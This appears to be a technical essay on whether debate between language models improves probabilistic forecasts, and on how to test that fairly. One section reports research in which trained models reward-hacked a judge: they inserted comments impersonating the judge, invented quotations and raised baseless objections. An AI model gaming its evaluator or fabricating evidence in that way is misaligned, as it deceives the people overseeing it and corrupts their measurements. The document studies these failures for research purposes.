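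Debaters who are assigned opposing sides will disagree even when the evidence doesn't warrant it. Suppose the evidence supports a 3% chance that the bill will pass, but two equally long cases lead the judge to say 15%. The judge's expected Brier score worsens by 0.12², or 0.014, about as much as a year of model progress improved scores on ForecastBench. Because the procedure always produces two sides, the judge should not treat their existence as a sign that the question is uncertain.

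A designer could skip the debate when the sealed forecasts agree. This is reasonable if different models independently arrived at 3% from strong evidence. It is riskier if the forecasts came from three copies of one model, because together they may be little more informative than one. Before skipping the debate, the designer could get a forecast from a different model, which takes one extra call, far fewer than a debate.

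## When the wrong argument persuades

Assigning sides stops advocates from conceding to each other, but the better arguer can still persuade the judge, even when defending the less likely outcome.

### A good story about an unlikely event

Suppose it is 1 June, and the question is whether a country's prime minister will leave office before 1 September. The YES advocate writes that the junior coalition party has threatened to quit over the budget. If the party quits, the advocate argues, the opposition will call a confidence vote, the government will lose by two or three votes, and a rival who has been gathering support for months will take over. The NO advocate writes that prime ministers have left office in only 3 of the last 60 quarters, and that the same party made the same threat in each of the last two years but stayed in the coalition.

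The NO advocate's case is duller but probably right. Four things have to happen for the YES advocate's story to come true. Suppose the party has a 30% chance of quitting. If it quits, there is a 60% chance of a confidence vote before September, then a 50% chance that the government loses it, and then a 50% chance that the prime minister leaves in time instead of staying on as caretaker. Multiplying these gives the story a 4.5% chance. Adding 3.5% for all the other ways she could leave office gives a forecast of 8%.

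Each added step makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people rate a detailed story as more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. If the judge rates every step as plausible and forecasts 35%, its expected Brier score doubles, from 0.074 to 0.147.

The story may also contain errors. The party's threat might date from last year's budget, or the advocate might have invented the rival's support, and a judge who doesn't check will believe either claim. No published experiment seems to have measured how often judges favor vivid scenarios over base rates in debates about future events, so the evidence has to come from other tasks.

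### Deciding what has already happened

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* uses 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market, but its models didn't forecast the answers. After the market had closed, they read up to ten web sources per question and decided whether the event had happened. In the deliberation condition, three models answered, read each other's answers and reasons without names attached, and answered again. The study assigned no sides and had no separate judge.

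| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 81.24% |
| OpenAI model alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek V3 alone | 82.42% |
| Independent answers, majority vote | 82.93% |
| Independent answers, votes weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Deliberation | 76.11% |

(The text identifies the OpenAI model as GPT-5 Nano and the tables as GPT-4o.)

Deliberation did worse than every model working alone. The author attributes this to "persuasive error propagation", in which confidently wrong models talk correct ones out of their answers. That would be a warning for debate too, but the study's counts don't support this explanation. After reading each other's reasons, the models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Even if every harmful change had made the group miss a question, and no helpful change had gained it one, the harmful changes would explain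 less than 4 of the 7 points that separate deliberation from independent voting.

Most of the loss in accuracy came before the models had read anything from each other. When all three gave the same first answer in the deliberation condition, they were right 80.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% in the independent condition. About 198 of the group's 284 wrong answers were unanimous from the start. The two conditions used different prompts, which may explain the difference. The study suggests that the exchange didn't help, since changes to answers were as likely to be wrong as right, but it is weak evidence that bad arguments beat good ones.

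Its examples of errors are more useful. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above about 6,700 between March 2025 and January 2026. It did, but all ten sources were forecasts published in 2023 and 2024. All three models answered NO because no source reported the rise. An advocate could make the same case to a judge without saying anything false. The judge would have to notice that the sources were published too early to report the rise, so the lack of a report isn't evidence against it.

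Another question was whether "Star" would appear on a Taylor Swift album. The rules were about words in the lyrics, but one model interpreted "Star" as a performer and answered NO with 75% confidence. The correct answer was YES. The other two models also answered NO, after failing to find the word in articles about the lyrics.

### How much a debater's confidence is worth

Models respond to confidence. In the tests of agreement collapse described earlier, many models changed their answers after reading a message that insisted on a different one with hardly any reasoning. Responding to confidence is a mistake only if confident debaters are no more likely to be right than less confident ones.

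*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) measured how confident ten models were of winning debates about policy. Each debate had three rounds, and after each speech the models privately bet between 0 and 100 on their chance of winning. Exactly one side wins each debate, so the bets should average 50.

| Debate | Average opening bet | Average closing bet |
|---|---|---|
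| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 75.2 |
| Copies that could see each other's bets | 63.5 | 74.2 |
| Copies told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 |

The models became more confident as they read the other side's arguments. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both debaters finished with confidence above 75%.

These bets are on winning a debate, not on whether an event will happen. The averages also don't show whether the more confident debater wins more often. If every debater exaggerated by the same 30 points, the judge could subtract that and still learn something from the difference between their bets.

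On the Kalshi questions, the average confidence of the three independent models was informative mainly when they agreed. In those cases, they were right 97.9% of the time when their confidence was above the median for all questions and 75.4% when it was below. When they disagreed, the majority was right 56.5% of the time with high confidence and 58.2% with low confidence. The second pair of figures is more relevant to debate, because a debate always presents the judge with disagreement. Relative confidence may still carry a little information, since weighting the votes by confidence changed eight of the group's answers, seven of them for the better (p = 0.07).

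A model's confidence can also mean the probability it gives to each word as it writes. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of confidence with the quality of arguments about how to grade school essays. One copy of GPT-4o-mini argued for a range of scores, another criticised its argument, and GPT-5-mini rated the reasoning of both. The average correlation between confidence and rated quality was 0.335 for the first copy and 0.177 for the critic. Confidence was also a better indicator of serious failures, such as invented evidence, in the first copy's arguments than in the critic's.

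These correlations are weak and probably overstated, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the word probabilities and reported the strongest result for each measure of quality. The preliminary results cover one task and don't show whether confident arguments led to correct grades. They give a judge little reason to trust an advocate's confidence, especially when the advocate is attacking the other side, but they don't establish that confident debaters are liars, which is what the paper's title suggests.

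A debater's tone may simply reflect its instructions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* told debaters to use "persuasive rhetoric", treat winning as their main objective and never concede. A debater following such a prompt would sound equally sure of an event with a 5% chance and one with a 95% chance, so its tone would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.

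### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An honest debater must find a false claim to expose it. In the 2018 game about counting primes, Bob always knows which half of Alice's count is wrong. But a dishonest debater can make what researchers call an obfuscated argument, which breaks an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the opponent can't tell which one is false, despite knowing that one must be. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

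In forecasting, an argument's flaw may consist of many small errors. Suppose a YES advocate says an event depends on 40 independent conditions all holding and gives each a 99.5% chance, which implies an 82% chance of the event. If the right figure for each condition is 95%, the event has only a 13% chance. The NO advocate may be sure that 82% is absurd, but each figure is off by only 4.5 points, so an objection to any one of them seems trivial.

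Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different game, called prover-estimator debate:

1. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability.
3. Alice picks one and argues that Bob's probability for it is too high, or that it is too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge.

If Bob suspects a hidden flaw, he no longer has to find it. He can give low probabilities to many subclaims, and Alice has to show that a particular probability is wrong. If neither of them can locate an error, Bob wins.

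The main theorem has two parts. An honest Alice can win if she can break her claim into subclaims she can solve and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, whether or not her argument is stable, with about as much computation as she uses. The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in the theorem caused by defining stability in terms of conditional probabilities.

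The guarantee doesn't carry over to forecasts that rest on judgement, even though Bob's job looks a lot like forecasting. It covers questions whose right answer has a proof that can be checked with a person's judgement and limited computation. On 1 June, nobody can prove that the prime minister will stay or go. A designer could instead ask whether the evidence supports a forecast above 20% and let a person judge each final step. At best, the debate would then show what that person would conclude after considering everything, and that conclusion could still be badly calibrated.

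Forecasting also lacks a safe default. If every way of breaking down a true claim is unstable, Alice loses. That is acceptable in AI oversight, where accepting a false claim can be worse than rejecting a true one. But in forecasting, a probability that is ten points too low worsens the expected Brier score as much as one that is ten points too high.

The procedure may still be useful without the guarantee. In the prime minister example, the NO advocate could put a probability on each of the four steps, and the YES advocate would have to contest one of them with evidence. The judge would see that the NO advocate's figures give the story a 4.5% chance, and the advocates would then argue about a narrower question, such as whether the chance of the party quitting is higher than 30%. The 40-condition argument would do badly because tiny changes in every figure would change its conclusion. This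 version of the procedure seems to be untested.

### Training debaters against a judge

In most of these experiments, the advocates were only prompted to debate, not trained to do it. Training would give them many chances to discover what fools the judge. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns its reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics. In the baseline condition, the model proposed a solution, and a weaker Gemini judge, which did not learn during the experiment, rewarded it if the answer seemed right. In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic, which received more reward when the judge accepted the solution less often. The researchers measured accuracy against the true answers, which the judge never saw.

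In the baseline condition, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. With a critic, accuracy levelled off instead of falling, and its peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline condition and 77.3% when the model trained on the true answers. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between those two conditions, although the gap was under five points.

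Debate worked only when Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 50 to 150 words. Without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time. The researchers think hacking the judge is the default outcome of debate training with current models unless someone restricts the players. They also told the critic to be an "honest broker" who confirmed correct solutions, but after training it behaved just like a critic told to attack, because the reward mattered more than the prompt.

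The critic behaved worst when the judge couldn't reason before answering and was limited to about 50 words. It invented quotations and falsely claimed that its opponent had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the proposer reply helped a lot, bringing accuracy after training with this weak judge close to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. Rebuttals added almost nothing in the untrained debates described earlier, so they may matter mainly when a judge can't check claims and an advocate has learned to bluff.

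Kenton and colleagues report that another team had worse results with a similar setup. The team trained a Qwen model on easier mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with baseless objections, so the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it learned to approve the solution in the first and attack it in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model had too little to learn because it could already solve most of the problems.

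Both experiments show that debate can improve the proposer while the critic misleads the judge. This is acceptable for the researchers' purpose. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the Gemini experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only the proposer's first answer after training. They would still consider the debate to be working correctly if the critic lied but the answers improved. But in a forecasting debate, the judge's probability is the answer, so a critic that misleads the judge makes the forecast worse.

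Training is also harder in forecasting. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible talk when there is no objective answer to check. When they trained on a fifth of the mathematics problems, the model learned to fool the judge faster. They suggest this is because a trick that fools the judge works on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. Forecasters have few resolved questions to train on, which would favour learning such tricks.

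Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, show that even when a judge is rarely wrong, its few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what a model learns. They also find cases in which adversarial debate is not the best way to learn from a judge.

The risk remains even without training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied models that learned to fool judges who had no answer key, and saw the same pattern when a judge only picked the best of several answers to coding and mathematics problems. A designer who has each advocate write many drafts and keeps the most persuasive one does something similar. Selecting drafts this way improved judges' accuracy in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, but those debates were about a story that contained the answer, and the honest debater could quote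 it.

### What the defences can do

The most reliable defence is to check sources. The automatic checks of quotations and dates described earlier would catch the critic's invented quotations and a year-old coalition threat. They would not have prevented the mistake about the S&P 500, where the sources were genuine but too old. To avoid that mistake, the judge needs to check whether the file contains any source recent enough to settle the point and, if it doesn't, draw no conclusion from the lack of evidence. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing, before deployment, whether a judge verifies a critic's claims. A forecaster can do this with little effort by planting a few false claims in old debates and counting how many the judge catches.

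A stated base rate gives the judge a number to compare with the story. The closest evidence comes from the betting experiment, where telling models that their chance of winning was exactly 50% lowered their average opening bet from 64 to 50. Their bets still rose to 57 by the end, so the effect of one reminder at the start may not last through a debate. Repeating the base rate just before the judge answers might help. The experiment also gave the models the correct number, while the advocates in a forecasting debate may disagree about which past cases to count, and a judge that relies too heavily on the wrong base rate will ignore good evidence.

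Hiding the advocates' confidence from the judge probably loses little useful information, since confidence seems to be only a weak guide when models disagree. The designer can forbid advocates to state a probability for the whole question and have a program remove bold type and capitals, both of which the trained critic used for emphasis. A confident tone is harder to remove. Another model could rewrite the arguments in neutral language, but it might drop a qualification or a fact. The probabilities of individual steps should stay visible, because they let the judge find the weak steps. No one seems to have tested hiding confidence from a forecasting judge.

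The crudest defence is to limit how far the debate can move the forecast. Suppose the judge's forecast on the prime minister question is 8% before the debate and 35% after it. If the designer lets the odds change by at most a factor of 3 in either direction, the final forecast is 21%. If 8% is right, this limit lowers the expected Brier score from 0.147 to 0.090.

But the limit would also apply if the NO advocate conceded that the prime minister had just announced her resignation for August. If the right forecast is now 97%, holding it at 21% adds 0.58 to the expected score. With these figures, the limit does more harm than good if more than about one question in eleven depends on such a fact. A better rule is to lift the limit when the debate produces a new, dated fact that the judge has verified, and keep it when the advocates only reinterpret what the judge had already read. The designer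 has to guess the size of the limit until there are resolved questions to fit it to. Since the limit is only arithmetic on two recorded forecasts, the designer can try several sizes on old debates without rerunning them.

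## Testing whether a debate is worth its cost

A debate gives a forecasting system more model calls, more evidence and a second look at the question, any of which could improve its scores. To find out whether the opposing arguments themselves help, a designer has to compare the debate with methods that have these advantages but no opposing advocates.

### The comparisons a fair test needs

| Alternative | What a win over it rules out |
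|---|---|
| One model, one forecast | The whole procedure adds nothing |
| The median of as many independent runs as the debate has calls | The gain comes from extra computing |
| The median of different models | The gain comes from mixing models |
| The same judge with the same evidence and no debate | The gain comes from a better judge or a better search |
| Consultancy | One advocate would have helped just as much |
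| One model's forecast, recalibrated | The gain comes from moving forecasts toward 50% |

The median forecast of several different models may be the hardest baseline for debate to beat. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) asked which models to combine when the number of forecasts is fixed. On Metaculus questions, the best combinations mixed accurate models whose errors differed. Grok 4 contributed disproportionately because its forecasts were less correlated with those of other leading models. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) reports that the choice of models can matter more than their number, but that choosing the most dissimilar models did not consistently help.

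In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), the best agent had a Brier score of 0.130 by itself. Averaging two of its forecasts with one from each of two clearly weaker agents improved the score to 0.125.

Their results also show why the judge needs the same evidence with and without the debate. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.131 when it did its own research and 0.153 when it had to rely on summaries prepared in advance. If the advocates can search and the judge working alone can't, a difference of this size could easily hide the effect of the arguments.

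In the consultancy comparison, the consultant should argue YES on a random half of the questions and NO on the rest, with as many words as the two advocates combined. In the last comparison, the designer should recalibrate both the single forecast and the debate's verdict, fitting each correction on earlier questions. In the 483-question study of conversation between copies of a model, the apparent gains disappeared after a similar adjustment.

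### Scoring every method on the same questions

A debate could score better than another method just because it was tested on easier questions. Murphy analysed the scores of 12 versions of a forecasting agent, each of which attempted 400 questions five times. Differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variance in scores, and differences between methods for only 2.7%. The remaining 35% includes random variation between runs, as well as methods doing unusually well or badly on particular questions.

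In a paired comparison, both methods answer the same questions, and the debate's loss is subtracted from the single forecast's loss on each one. Suppose that on a hard question the single forecast has a log loss of 1.20 and the debate 1.15, and that on an easy question they have 0.11 and 0.08. Each method's loss varies by more than a point between the questions, but the differences between the methods are only 0.05 and 0.03. The average of these differences estimates the gain from debate.

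### How many questions

To plan a test, the designer needs the gain worth detecting, d, and the standard deviation of the paired differences, s. The usual requirements are a 5% two-sided significance test and 80% power, meaning that the test detects a true gain of size d four times in five. The number of questions is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Schneider and Schramm found standard deviations of 0.117 in mixed groups that shared their evidence and 0.237 in mixed groups that divided it.

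| True gain in log loss | Questions needed if s = 0.117 | Questions needed if s = 0.237 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 70 | 280 |
| 0.02 | 270 | 1,100 |
| 0.01 | 1,070 | 4,400 |

Detecting a gain of 0.02 without pairing would take about 14,700 questions for each method, because the log losses themselves had a standard deviation of about 0.61.

The larger value of s is safer for planning. Both values come from comparing a group's forecast before and after its members read each other's reasons, so the two forecasts had a lot in common. A debate's verdict will probably differ more from the median of several separate models than those two forecasts differed from each other.

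With Schneider and Schramm's 202 questions, a test would detect a true gain of 0.02 about 68% of the time at the smaller standard deviation and 22% of the time at the larger. Small tests also overestimate the gains they detect. At the larger standard deviation, a measured gain would be significant only if it were at least 0.033, more than 1.5 times the true gain.

Liptay and colleagues tested agents on a larger set of 1,417 questions, which they say can detect differences of 0.004 in Brier score. This looks optimistic, since their published 95% intervals have margins of error ranging from about 0.0045 to 0.011. The set should still be large enough to detect a gain like the 0.009 improvement in Brier score in Schneider and Schramm's best condition.

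The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but many forecasting questions depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster in 2023 answering questions about US politics in 2025. If the forecaster assumes that one candidate will win the presidential election and bases every answer on that, they have a 50% chance of an excellent score. Similarly, if a debate persuades the judge of one claim about the election, the judge's forecasts could be right or wrong on all these questions at once.

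If questions come in groups of m and the paired differences within a group have correlation r, n questions give only as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, 270 questions give as much information as about 123 independent ones. The designer can allow for this with a bootstrap that draws whole groups of related questions at random, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this thousands of times.

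### Leakage

Waiting for questions to resolve is slow, so researchers usually run a backtest, in which models answer already resolved questions as if it were an earlier date. Information from after that date can reach the model through its search results or its training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* adds a less obvious route, economic statistics that agencies have revised since the forecast date.

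Date limits on a search engine don't keep out all later information. Paleka and colleagues limited a search to pages from January to September 2024 and got a page dated 14 January that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced in October. The order of the results can also reveal later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

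Murphy used four defences: date limits on searches, a second model that filtered out results with later information, date limits on data tools, and a block on pages likely to show the outcome. Another model audited part of the test and flagged only 1.5% of the results that had passed the filter, but flagged results appeared in 14 of the 76 questions that used web search (18%). The filter had also removed 30% of the results that the auditing model considered clean.

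Leakage probably favours debate. If each page independently had a 1.5% chance of leaking the outcome, a judge reading 20 pages would see a leak 26% of the time, while two advocates reading 60 pages between them would find one 60% of the time. An advocate also has a strong incentive to quote the page that settles the question. Giving every method the same file equalises the number of pages available but doesn't remove this incentive, so the designer should check for leaks in the transcripts of the debates that improved the forecast most.

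Leakage from training is harder to see. Paleka and colleagues found that the knowledge cutoff dates developers publish are unreliable, and suggest leaving a gap of a few months. The model's release date is a safer limit. Liptay and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ends in January 2026, seemed to know things that nobody could have known in October 2025, when their questions began. Accuracy alone may not reveal leakage. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of models that interpret central bank statements, finds that economic series are too short for a comparison of forecasts with and without the suspect model to detect it.

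The choice of questions can leak the answer too. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If that question appears in a 2025 test of resolved questions, the answer must be NO, because a YES could not have been confirmed yet. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another were easy to answer for this kind of reason. A designer can avoid this by using only questions that could have been resolved either way by the date of the test.

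### Copied market prices

Many test questions come from prediction markets, whose prices are already good forecasts. In Murphy's test, submitting the market price unchanged scored 81.5 on the Brier Index, where higher is better. His full system scored 83.8 on the same questions, and the difference was not significant. Advocates who quote the price could therefore give the judge a good forecast even if the rest of the debate added nothing.

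The designer can either remove prices from the evidence for every method, or give prices to every method and use the unchanged price as another baseline. The second option is better if the finished system will have access to prices. Live tests have this problem too, because a model can look up the current price.

### Backtests and live tournaments

A live test avoids leakage but takes much longer. Reaching 270 to 1,100 questions would take two to six tournaments the size of the one Schneider and Schramm used, and newer models might replace the ones in the test before it finished. The designer also can't repeat a live test with a different debate format, because new information keeps appearing online.

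Liptay and colleagues saved an average of about 10,100 web pages for each question in October 2025, before the outcomes were known, and their agents could search only those pages. A designer could test a debate and its alternatives on the same saved pages as often as they liked. However, the models' training must end before October 2025, which rules out many newer ones.

It makes sense to first use a backtest to choose a debate format and estimate the gain, then enter the debate and the best competing method in a live tournament. One live round will probably be too small to confirm a gain of 0.02, but it can show that a large backtest gain came from leakage, because a gain from leakage should mostly disappear in the live round.

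### A strong forecaster without debate

Murphy's Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster is a good example of a system that a debate has to beat. A single model researches the question in up to ten steps. At each step it updates the running record described earlier, then chooses what to search for or read next. The prompt includes the market price if there is one and a base rate otherwise. The system runs five times and combines the forecasts, and the version in the main comparison also recalibrates the result.

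On 400 ForecastBench questions, the system scored 73.3 on the Brier Index. A baseline with no language model, which submitted only market prices and base rates, scored 69.9. The difference was significant, but none of the three competing agents significantly beat the baseline. These were backtests, so the system's performance on live questions is uncertain.

Murphy also ran ablations, which remove one component to measure its contribution. The record helped the two Gemini models mainly on market questions. It added 5.3 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro on these questions, compared with 0.7 on questions about data such as share prices and temperatures. It also made that model's market forecasts more consistent between runs, reducing their standard deviation from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0. GPT-5.4 showed neither benefit. In a smaller test, keeping only the record and the latest search result did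 no detectable harm.

An earlier version of *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) claimed that the record, the method of combining runs and the recalibration all contributed. It reported the largest gain, about 6 points, for the whole system with Kimi K2.5. The later version leaves out the Kimi results because they were misleading. On market questions, Kimi submitted a forecast in 82.4% of cases with the record but only 6.2% without it, and each failed run without the record counted as a forecast of 50%. A debate has several calls that can fail, so a test should report failures for every method and handle them in the same way.

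One of Murphy's examples suggests that a debate might help when only one run finds an important fact. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025. Only one of the five runs found that the site uses fixed map images, which someone has to redraw. Its forecast was 28%, but the average was 57%, and the answer turned out to be NO. A NO advocate who found this fact could have drawn the judge's attention to it, while averaging gave that run's forecast only a fifth of the weight. This is only one case, and in Murphy's preliminary tests, averaging beat a model that read every run's reasoning.

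### Trying many versions

A designer who tries enough formats will eventually find one that appears to work. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 38 prompts, including a plain control, on 100 ForecastBench questions with four models from 2024. If none of the 37 alternatives had any effect, about two would still differ significantly from the control by chance.

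The best prompt asked the models to reason about frequencies and lowered the Brier score by 0.014. The p-value for this result was 0.01 on its own and 0.13 after the standard correction for 37 comparisons. The paper also lists a value of 0.77, apparently because the correction was applied twice. Only two prompts differed significantly from the control after correction, and both made forecasts worse. One asked for Bayesian reasoning and raised the score by 0.030. The other asked the models to propose, evaluate and select an answer, and raised it by 0.033. The prompt that had one model simulate a debate lowered the score by 0.003, well within the range of chance.

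Some of the prompts may have helped even though the study found no reliable gain. The reported test statistics suggest that it would often have missed a true gain smaller than about 0.015, which is roughly a year of model progress on ForecastBench. The models were also much weaker than current ones.

Three judge models, three word limits and two speaking orders already make 18 versions of a debate. The designer should choose among them on one set of questions, then test the chosen version once on a fresh set. The designer should tune and test the alternatives to debate in the same way, since a tuned debate would have an unfair advantage over an untuned median of forecasts.

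### Counting the cost

Suppose a debate has four advocate turns (two openings and two replies) and the judge reads it in both orders, for a total of six calls. Comparing the debate with six independent forecasts would match the number of calls but not necessarily the cost, because the calls differ in length and providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word.

In this example, the evidence file has 10,000 tokens and each call produces 1,000. Each advocate reads only the file before writing an opening, then reads the file and both openings before writing a reply. The judge reads the file and all four arguments. The example uses the prices Murphy lists for Gemini 3.1 Pro in September 2026, which are $2 per million tokens read and $12 per million written.

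| | Debate | Six independent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 72,000 | 60,000 |
| Tokens written | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Cost per question | $0.216 | $0.192 |
| Calls that must run one after another | 3 | 1 |

An independent forecast costs $0.032 and the debate costs 6.75 times as much, so a fair test compares the debate with seven independent forecasts. If the system also makes three independent forecasts before the debate, the comparison should be with ten. The debate also takes about three times as long, because its stages run one after another.

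The cost of research can change how debate compares with separate runs. Liptay and colleagues' Gemini agent cost $0.30 per question, mostly for finding and reading sources, so six separate runs would cost $1.80. A debate based on one such search would be much cheaper, but the six runs might find more evidence. The designer should therefore compare methods at the same total cost, including searches, failed calls and repeated debates.

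Spending more can improve forecasts even without debate. Liptay and colleagues' best system cost $1.68 per question, about three times as much as their best single agent, and lowered the Brier score by 0.011. The system combines several techniques, and they warn that it may be overfitted to their questions.

### When to keep the debate

Before the final test, the designer should decide how large a gain would justify the debate's extra delay and complexity, such as a 0.01 reduction in log loss. The designer then compares the debate with every alternative on fresh questions at equal cost, after recalibration, and looks at the 95% interval for the debate's advantage over the strongest alternative.

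- Keep the debate if the whole interval is above 0.01 and a live round doesn't contradict the result.
- Drop it if the whole interval is below 0.01.
- If the interval includes 0.01, use the alternative and collect more questions if a gain of that size would be worth the expense.

With 1,100 independent questions and a standard deviation of 0.237, the interval extends 0.014 on either side of the measured gain. A measured gain of 0.03 would justify keeping the debate, and a loss of 0.005 would justify dropping it. A gain of 0.02 would be statistically significant but not enough to keep the debate, because the interval, from 0.006 to 0.034, would include gains too small to justify it.
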